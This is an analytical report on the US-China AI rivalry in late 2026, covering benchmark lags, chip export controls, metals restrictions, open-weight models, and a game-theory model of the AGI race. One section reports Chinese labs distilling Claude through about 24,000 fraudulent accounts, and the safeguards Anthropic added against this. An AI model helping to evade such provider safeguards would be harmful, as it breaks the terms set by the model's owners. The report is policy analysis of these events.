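CAISI also estimated the gap in months. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that it was level with models only two months old. Some of CAISI's benchmarks are not public, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for those. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly puts the lag of open-weight models at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and its questions may also end up in the training data. CAISI is part of the US government, so its findings call for some caution, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which made it harder to pick ones that favored American models.

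Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index. It found that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. In a later comparison, it found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026.

Those two figures for 2026 don't seem to match. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points would equal about seven months. Much of the difference is probably because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi's lag was therefore about five months measured against Gemini, or more than eight measured against GPT-5.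 In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that measuring against the next model above understates the lag, while measuring against the next one below overstates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's results.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, a difference equal to roughly nine months of progress at the frontier.

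### The open-weight comparison of December 2026

The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). It uses the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes for comparisons over long periods. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score.

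China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months, measured by how far each country's best model trails the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December with a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier. This is a change from 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind.

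Kimi's lag depends on when one measures it. It was 52 days when Moonshot launched the model and 64 when it published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. The lag then grew to 93 days only because another month passed. Raschka also matches each model with the next one above it, which tends to make the lag look short. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, well above Kimi.

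Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index in October 2026. But by December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Chinese models seem to be further behind in hacking. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for top American models. This comparison rests on little evidence, since CAISI estimated Kimi's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. The gap has narrowed over time. According to The Decoder, a British government institute put open models four to seven months behind in hacking, compared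 with six to ten months at the start of 2025.

Forecasts of the gap disagree even about its direction. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and the length they can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is

$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4 \text{ months}$$

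Mozilla also estimates that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. A small error in either rate would greatly change that estimate, so it's a weak basis for a forecast. By contrast, Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a Chinese lag of up to nine months.

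The best public Chinese models appear to have been three to eight months behind American models in late 2026. Harder and less familiar tests produced the longer estimates. The gap narrowed during the year on most measures. CAISI's April evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. In July, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as an American model released six months earlier, in December 2025.

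The American lead at the frontier matters most where a somewhat better model can do something that the next-best one can't. China's lead in open-weight models helps it win users who care about price and control, but American companies also benefit because they can download the same models and build on them.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these estimates use models that outsiders can test, but developers also have unreleased models. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Chinese developers also finish their models before launching them, and a secret Chinese military model would not appear in any public index.

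If $h_{US}$ and $h_{CN}$ are the times that American and Chinese developers hold a model back before releasing it, then

$$\text{true lag} = \text{public lag} + h_{US} - h_{CN}$$

If both sides hold their models back equally long, the public lag equals the true lag. But if the public lag is two months, and the American developer waited four months to release its model while the Chinese one waited only one, the true lag is five months. American developers may well wait longer, since a leader is freer to delay a release for safety testing and a follower needs attention. However, we have little public evidence on how long either side waits, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than the public one.

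### Talent

Segal writes that the United States attracts the world's most talented AI researchers, while China trains close to half of the top tier. Many researchers therefore count as a Chinese or an American strength, depending on the statistic. Chan notes that as many as half of the researchers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese.

The American AI effort benefits from Chinese graduates as long as they want to work in the United States and can get visas. If more of them stayed in China, China would gain researchers and the United States would lose them. Unlike its stock of chips, this American advantage depends on where the graduates choose to work.

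The data on where researchers go are too old to show a trend, but counts of notable AI models give some indirect evidence. Stanford counted 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024. Caixin Global reports 50 and 30 from Stanford's latest index. The American lead has fallen from about four to one to less than two to one. This change may reflect money and compute as well as talent, and the counts depend on what Stanford considers notable.

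### Adoption in industry

China clearly leads in the spread of open-weight models. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and developers have built more new versions from them. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But downloads are free, and a downloaded model may never be used. Most of the best American models are available only for a fee, and they bring in far more revenue, which helps pay for the next generation.

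Chinese models are also less of a bargain than their reputation suggests. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

There is less evidence about AI in factories and other physical work. Zhou's *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (2026) presents an American survey as favourable to China in this area. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. He thinks American companies may struggle to match China's supply chain, but he regards Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving cars. Caixin Global, citing Stanford's index, notes that robots succeeded at only about 12 percent of real-world tasks, so a country that makes many robots may not yet have much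 useful work for them.

Li cites a forecast by a research institute at China Telecom that China will process 100 quadrillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in 2026 and more than 35 quintillion in 2030, a 350-fold increase. China Telecom has a business interest in such growth, and comparing the two countries would require an American figure counted in the same way.

Wide adoption would help China if most of the economic gains come from using fairly good models in many workplaces, but much less if those workplaces soon need models that only the leading American companies can provide.

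### What each side is trying to do

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy, rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He points to the national AI plan of 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" programme, both of which aim to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services.

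In his account, China is running several AI races at once. It is trying to make models more efficient, for instance by using only part of a model for each piece of text or by storing the model's numbers less precisely. It is also trying to get as many people and companies as possible to use Chinese models, and to build AI into cars, robots and other machines. In addition, China is trying to make nearly all of its own chips and chipmaking equipment.

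Other evidence suggests that China is also pursuing AGI. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving it. According to the official account, an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to developing 通用人工智能. The phrase can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", so it's unclear what the leaders wanted. The size of Chinese models may be better evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, and a company that only wanted cheap tools for factories would have little reason to build a model that large.

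The dispute is partly about why Chinese developers work so hard on efficiency and adoption. Chan cites both Beijing's priorities and the shortage of compute and capital. A government that preferred wide application would keep to it even if chips became plentiful, while one that wanted AGI but lacked chips would behave much the same today and change course once it had them. An assessor could therefore learn more by watching how China uses new chips as its supply grows. Using most of them to run models for businesses and public services would support Chan, while using them for training runs as large as America's would support his critics.

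The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek look much more like their American rivals than the contrast between national strategies suggests. That contrast is often misleading because people compare the Chinese government's plans with the ambitions of American companies. Many of those companies' leaders, Segal notes, expect that larger models could lead to superintelligence within three to five years. The American government doesn't always want the same thing as these companies. Segal describes a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while still using its model in military operations.

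Chan's account convincingly describes official Chinese policy, but it is a weaker guide to what the leading Chinese developers want or what Beijing would do with more compute. Which country the difference in aims helps depends on how valuable a lead in the most capable models turns out to be.

### The differences and their direction

The ratings of confidence below are judgements based on the quality and age of the evidence.

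| Difference in late 2026 | Direction of change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The United States has far more AI compute | Widening, though Chinese chip output is growing | High on who leads, medium on the size of the gap |
| China generates much more electricity | Widening | High for total supply, low for power that data centres can use |
| The United States has far more private capital, and China relies more on the state | Widening in dollars | High for private money, low for Chinese state spending |
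| The best public American models lead by about three to eight months | Narrowed during 2026 | High on who leads, low on the exact gap because of unreleased models |
| China's best open-weight model leads America's by about three months | Has moved from an American to a Chinese lead since 2024 | Medium, because the estimate uses one index |
| The United States attracts top researchers, and China trains many of them | Possibly moving towards China | Low, because the data are old |
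| China leads in downloads of open-weight models, and the United States leads in revenue | Towards China in downloads, unclear in industry | Medium for downloads, low for use in industry |
| Beijing emphasises wide application, and American developers emphasise the frontier | No clear change | Medium for official policy, low for what China would do with more chips |

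## How each side's moves change the other's

American policy produced part of the American lead in compute. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the best AI chips from China. China has stockpiled chips, smuggled them, made its own, trained models with fewer of them and restricted exports of metals that chipmakers need. Some of this was a response to the controls, and some would have happened anyway. An assessor has to separate the two to judge what effects, good and bad, the controls had.

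### The first controls and the rush for chips

The first American move was only partly a response to China. In August 2022 the US government limited sales of software for designing the most advanced chips, as Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) records. The same month, it privately told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. China was holding large military exercises around Taiwan at the time. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), an American official denies that the exercises caused the controls but says that "steps that were well under way became all the more urgent". China's behaviour therefore probably affected the timing of the controls more than their content.

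On 16 September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department published the main rules on 7 October. *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three layers of restrictions, which blocked sales of advanced chips, the software and machines for making them, and the components for building those machines.

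Nvidia responded by designing two chips, the A800 and H800, that stayed just within the limits. It sold them to China until the Commerce Department closed the loophole in October 2023. Chinese companies used the interval to stock up. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered \$5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery the following year. Some of those orders reflected ordinary demand, since ChatGPT came out less than two months after the controls and developers everywhere wanted more chips. One could estimate the stockpiling by comparing Chinese orders with those of European or Japanese buyers, who had no reason to fear a cutoff.

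Smuggling is easier to classify, because people have little reason to smuggle a chip they can buy legally. The amount is much less certain. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre. Alibaba might have rented some capacity there even without the export controls, to serve customers in Southeast Asia. To tell how much was a response to the controls, one would need to know whether the chips were serving those customers or training models for use in China.

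### Chinese chips, and American chips that China refused

China set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the US export controls. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also notes that Chinese policy already sought "self-reliance" and restricted foreign companies' market access as Chinese ones caught up. The controls brought customers to this existing programme. Before 2022, Chinese AI developers had little reason to choose a weaker Chinese chip over one from Nvidia.

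A rough test would compare AI chips with older kinds of chip that China could still import freely. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the growth rates of Chinese investment in AI chips before and after the controls, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the same rates for the older chips, then

$$\text{effect of the controls} \approx (a_1 - a_0) - (b_1 - b_0)$$

Suppose growth in AI-chip investment rose from 20 to 50 percent a year, while growth in older-chip investment rose from 15 to 25 percent. Using older chips as the baseline, an assessor would attribute 20 of the 30 extra percentage points to the controls. That would still overstate their effect, because the worldwide AI boom raised demand for AI chips in particular. The assessor would also need to check how fast AI-chip investment grew in countries that the controls didn't affect.

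In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, and in July it agreed to let them resume. According to Energy Daily, Beijing reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying the H20 soon afterwards, which pushed them towards domestic chips.

Much the same happened with the H200, a considerably better chip. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out a case-by-case review of licence applications. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the change came with a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the United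 States on their way to foreign customers. According to an export-control calendar from the Japanese company Timewell, Washington granted licences, but China blocked the H200 at customs.

Beijing's refusal of these chips suggests that it wanted a domestic industry for its own reasons, and not only as a response to American restrictions. But Chinese officials may also have learned from the controls not to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time, and loosening the rules wouldn't undo that lesson.

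Washington tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, targeting data centres owned by third parties. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to supply centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule took effect on 19 November. By then Nvidia had announced that it would stop selling the H200 in China, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports.

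### Restrictions on metals

China's clearest retaliation has been to restrict exports of metals. On 2 December 2024 the US government added about 140 companies to its trade blacklist and extended its export controls to the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In September 2025 Washington extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced much wider licensing requirements for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and many kinds of advanced equipment. Both sides suspended their 2025 measures in November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea.

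The timing strongly suggests retaliation, but China had required licences for gallium and germanium since 2023 and might have wanted such controls anyway. One way to tell is to see which restrictions ease when relations improve. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China had also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony in November 2025, and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that a separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in force throughout. The general ban therefore looks like a bargaining tool, and the military ban more like settled policy.

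### More efficient training

Chinese developers have also learned to get more from each chip. In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a model it had trained on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export controls. The H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100, so DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage that traffic, probably in response to the controls. DeepSeek also used less precise numbers and ran only part of the model for each piece of text. Those methods save money on any chip, so developers would probably have adopted them without the controls.

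Dates can also help show whether one side's move was a response to the other's. On 23 November 2026, four days after the rule on overseas data centres took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4. The company says a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. Z.ai could not have developed that design in four days, so the design can't be a response to the new rule, though earlier shortages may have encouraged it.

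Greater efficiency reduces the damage from controls, but how much depends on what the other side does. Suppose each country starts with 100 units of compute and controls cut China's to 50. Chinese developers then find a technique that gets 1.6 times as much from each chip, and American developers later copy it.

| Stage | China's effective compute | America's effective compute | China's as a share of America's |
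|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| After the controls | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| China finds the technique | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| American developers adopt it | 80 | 160 | 50% |

In absolute terms, China has recovered most of what it lost. It can again perform a task that needs 70 units, which was out of reach after the controls, however much compute the Americans have. But it has recovered nothing relative to the United States, because it is back to half the American level. A claim that efficiency has "defeated" the controls may therefore be true for a particular task but false for a race to train the largest model.

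China's loss from the controls also depends on whether anyone would have found the technique without them. If so, China would have had 160 units without the controls instead of 80, so it has lost 80. If developers found the technique only because of the shortage, China would have had 100 without the controls, so it has lost 20, while American developers have gained 60 from a Chinese invention. This second case is plausible because developers publish many of their methods.

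### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers everywhere do this, often to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over Chinese developers using American models as teachers against the wishes of the companies that own them.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer said this method, called distillation, appeals to developers with few chips because they can use one expensive query many times. The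 Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

The American complaints concern a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 150,000, less than 1 percent. These figures leave out anything the companies took from other American models or through accounts that Anthropic missed, but they suggest that the volume of copying doesn't by itself explain which Chinese models are good.

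Anthropic argues that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are, because people mistake copied abilities for independent progress. That seems reasonable. It also argues that distillation strengthens the case for controls, since distilling at scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing. A developer does need chips to train the student model, but the teacher model's answers come from chips that Anthropic runs, so distillation also lets the developer do less computing of its own. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because the accused companies are its competitors.

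American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. An American official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work replied that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

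Recent safeguards make these claims testable. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, a change that makes a model's reasoning harder to extract. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next release or two, most of all in the skills Anthropic says its rivals targeted, such as coding and using software tools.

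There is some early evidence of an effect. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards were part of the reason. The rule on overseas data centres can't explain the original delay, but it may push the launch into 2027, and from now on the effects of the safeguards and the rule will be hard to separate. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it began to distil models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Safeguards are therefore less effective when only two companies have them than they would be if all of them did.

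### Open weights

A developer short of chips has a practical reason to publish its model's weights, since users can then run the model on their own machines. A bank in Europe might run Kimi on Nvidia chips that Moonshot could not buy, which looks like a way around the controls. A shortage of chips can't be the only motive, since Meta published the weights of its Llama models when it could buy all the chips it could afford. A Chinese developer may simply want foreign users who would hesitate to send their data to a company in Beijing.

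Following a Chinese developer as its supply of compute grows could show whether a shortage of compute was the main reason it published its best models. If it starts selling access to them instead, the shortage probably was the main reason. If it keeps publishing them, it values influence or reputation more.

Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, find that both governments' AI action plans now call for open models, a change for the United States, which had relied on closed ones. They recommend more support for American open models and adjustments to export controls, so that China gains less influence by spreading its technology. The release of the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026 intensified the argument, and Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, treated it as a case of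 China profiting from American work. Zhou reports that Washington has relied on technical defences, limits on what public bodies may buy, and support for American competitors. As of October, it had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation.

### Who pays more for each move

One way to judge these moves is by cost imposition, or how much each makes the other side spend. As with the American bombers, only spending beyond what that side would have spent anyway should count. Good figures are scarce, so the last column below gives rough judgements.

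| Move | Cost to the side making it | Cost to the other side | Who probably pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Lost sales, and perhaps a stronger competitor later | Fewer and weaker chips, and heavy spending to replace them | China so far |
| Chinese restrictions on metals | Lost sales, and new mines and refineries abroad | Higher prices and shortages | The United States at first, perhaps China later |
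| Chinese distillation of American models | Fees for access, and dependence on the leader | A shorter lead, and spending on defences | The United States |
| American safeguards against distillation | Engineering work and less convenience for honest customers | Later or weaker models | China |
| Chinese open-weight releases | Lost fees | Price competition for closed models, partly offset by free use of open ones | Unclear |

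The case for the chip controls on this measure is that the United States and its allies already own the supply chain that China has to rebuild. The American cost is mostly lost sales. Nvidia, for example, took a charge of \$4.5 billion on unsold H20s and related commitments after the April 2025 restrictions. But when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers much of what China would have bought. China has to pay for new factories, waste more material on older machines, and accept delays. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

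However, a chip factory is also an asset, so spending that looks like a burden in 2026 may look like an investment in 2036. Unlike Soviet air defences, a Chinese chip industry could one day hurt the United States by taking customers from Nvidia around the world. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned in September 2025 that American curbs and Chinese policy together would speed this up, and said of Chinese chipmakers, "They're nanoseconds behind us." He was speaking for a company that wanted to sell in China, and most evidence puts Chinese chips much further behind, but he could still be right about the incentives that the curbs and Chinese policy create.

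The controls also hurt other countries. After the November rule, Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell about 7 percent, from \$7.72 an hour at the end of October to \$7.19 on 24 November. If the rule caused the fall, American developers who rent chips gained a little at the expense of data centre owners.

China's retaliation cost it little, at least in the short run. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on exports of gallium and germanium would reduce American output by \$3.4 billion. Chinese exporters would have lost far less. But such a ban gives other countries a reason to refine the metals themselves, just as chip controls give China a reason to make its own chips.

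The chip controls have probably cost China more than the United States so far. Over ten years, the comparison depends mainly on whether the new Chinese factories become competitive without protection. Nobody has separated the extra spending the controls caused from what Beijing would have spent on self-reliance anyway, so any exact ratio of Chinese to American costs would be guesswork.

### The organisations behind the moves

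Neither the US nor the Chinese government has acted as a single player, although the discussion so far has treated "Washington" and "Beijing" that way. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the chip controls, yet its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room in early November 2026. The new rule followed within weeks, two days before Trump arrived in China for a summit.

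Companies also push for different policies. Nvidia wanted Chinese customers, while Anthropic has long supported controls that also hold back its Chinese competitors. Huang had helped arrange the H200 sales with Trump. He resigned in November after a scandal linked him to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American agencies were investigating over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Within days Nvidia ended the sales, although the US government still allowed them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, who said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". An analyst who modelled the United States as one rational planner would have had little chance of predicting this.

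Chinese AI developers want the best chips they can get now, while officials responsible for industry want them to buy Chinese ones. The refusals of the H20 and H200 favoured the officials. Provinces also want to attract data centres, and in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large centres that used Chinese chips. These discounts make weaker, power-hungry chips more attractive and hide part of their cost in local budgets. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories, while developers such as Moonshot use it to keep up with American models.

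How each side sees the other's organisations also affects its response. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says officials in Beijing attribute the November curbs partly to divisions within the Trump administration. If those officials are right, China has more to gain from courting the president than from punishing the United States. China threatened countermeasures, but five days after the rule took effect it extended the suspension of its metals ban. The extension lasts two months, compared with a year for the previous suspension, and ends shortly after the 10 January deadline for renewing the trade truce. Beijing was apparently being conciliatory while keeping the ban available as a threat.

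### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), simplifies the race to two identical countries that each choose a pace for developing AGI without knowing the other's choice. The baseline pace leaves room for reducing risks, and the accelerated pace gives this up for speed. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives $A$, while the other receives $B$. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to $x$, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose $c$ because of greater risks such as misuse, loss of control or war.

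Take $A = 100$, $B = 20$, $x = 0.3$ and $c = 10$. The expected payoffs, with Blue's first, are as follows.

| | Red: baseline | Red: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Blue: baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Blue: accelerated | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Blue does better by accelerating whatever Red does, since 66 is more than 60 and 50 is more than 34. Red is in the same position, so both accelerate and get 50, although both could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

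$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

Here the left side is 16. If $c$ were 25, a country that accelerated alone would get only 51, so neither country would want to abandon a shared baseline. But if both were already accelerating, neither would want to stop, because a country that held back alone would get 19 instead of 35. Each country would therefore need to trust the other to hold back, so Abraham and colleagues stress ways for each to verify what the other is doing.

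The study's formula is more favourable to cooperation than its summary, which compares the first-mover advantage with the risks of acceleration. In the example, being first is worth 80 more than being second ($A - B = 80$), but cooperation becomes possible once the shared cost exceeds 16. Accelerating only improves a country's chance of winning, so the shared cost should be compared with the expected gain from accelerating, which is always less than half of $A - B$.

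Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability $p$. Until it arrives, a country earns $C$ per round if both keep to the baseline and $F$ if it alone accelerates. When countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives, a shared baseline is stable if

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\big[(0.5 - x)(A - B) - c\big] < C - F$$

With the first set of numbers and $p = 0.9$, the left side is about 0.67, so each country has to earn at least that much more per round from the baseline than from accelerating alone. This may be hard, since faster progress also brings better products to sell. If each country can instead punish the other by accelerating for good, and AGI is probably still far off, cooperation requires only that both earn more from a shared baseline than from racing each other. But the punishment works only if they can detect cheating.

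The formula also suggests that distillation and open-weight models could reduce the incentive to race, an effect neither side seems to discuss. Both make second place more valuable, because a follower can use much of what the leader has built. If $B$ rises from 20 to 60 in the first example, the left side of the dilemma condition falls from 16 to 8. This is below the shared cost of 10, so the dilemma disappears and a shared baseline becomes stable. Chip controls and safeguards against distillation make second place worse, and could make both countries more eager to race. This argument depends on how well the game describes the competition, but the added incentive to race is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of a longer lead.

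Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out much of the actual competition. They assume that both countries have the same information, value the outcomes equally and move at the same time. In the game, countries control the pace of development, but in the United States private companies mostly set it. The researchers also treat building AGI and spreading its use as one prize, though they note that China may care more about spreading its use.

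The game also lets a country choose only its own speed, while export controls are meant to slow the other side. This omission matters at least as much for the events since 2022. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, comes closer by adding sabotage. When the two countries play once, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Chip controls and bans on metal exports are milder than sabotage in the usual sense, but they pose a similar problem, because each government can hurt the other and neither wants to be the only one to stop.

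## What an AI lead would be worth in different futures

The race game assumes a value for being first, but nobody knows the real value. A better AI model is an input, like a better aircraft engine, and governments want the results, such as more wealth, a stronger military or more influence over other countries. An assessor who writes that the United States is "ahead in AI" still has to name the outcome the lead should bring about, such as deterring an attack on Taiwan, and explain how the models would help.

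### How AI could change what counts as power

*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) is an early attempt at this, written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It draws on a 2016 summer study of AI for ONA, so it gives some idea of how people around the office approached the subject. Daniels and Chang define power as a state's relative ability to achieve what it wants in international affairs. They don't think any general formula can measure it, although a survey they cite had counted 69 proposed formulas by 2011. One of their counterexamples, taken from Marshall, is Japan, which in 1938 had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product but still built a navy that could challenge the Americans.

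They ask instead how a major invention changes what makes a country powerful. In the scorecard formula, an invention can add indicators, change the weights on the old ones, and change the goal that the total is supposed to measure.

New technologies can create new sources of power, as railways did with steel and nuclear weapons did with uranium. For AI, Daniels and Chang discuss compute and the ability of organisations to adapt. To use AI, an armed force has to collect, label and clean its data, notice when an enemy has tampered with it, and test systems whose workings nobody fully understands. Organisations often resist such changes. For example, the US Air Force added long-range missiles to its bombers only after direct pressure from Eisenhower.

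Among the older sources of power, they expect population to matter less, because planners may come to count autonomous weapons and chips the way they once counted recruits. They expect good scientists to matter more, because AI tools make each one more productive. The second prediction now looks weaker than the first, because if AI systems come to do most of the research, the number of scientists will matter less and the number of chips more. That would favour the United States even if more Chinese researchers stayed at home.

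The idea that AI could change states' goals is the most speculative part. Before industrialisation, conquest was one of the main ways for states to get richer, and afterwards they could also do so by raising productivity. Daniels and Chang suggest that AI could make controlling a population much cheaper. East Germany's secret police needed more than 1.5 percent of the population as staff or informers, and cameras and software could do much of that work. They also suggest that China might come to see AI-driven propaganda as its best way of absorbing Taiwan, in which case an assessor who compared only missiles and ships would miss the method China considered most promising.

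They conclude that the outlook favours the United States because they expect its slow institutions to be a temporary problem and the harm from intellectual conformity in China to last. They give little evidence that one problem will outlast the other and admit that they can only speculate, so their framework is more useful than their forecast.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would affect the rivalry. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give a country dominance. It would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. An AGI that needs \$300,000 of computing a year to replace a \$100,000 analyst adds nothing to a country's output, though a general might still pay for its speed in a crisis.

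Stokes names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
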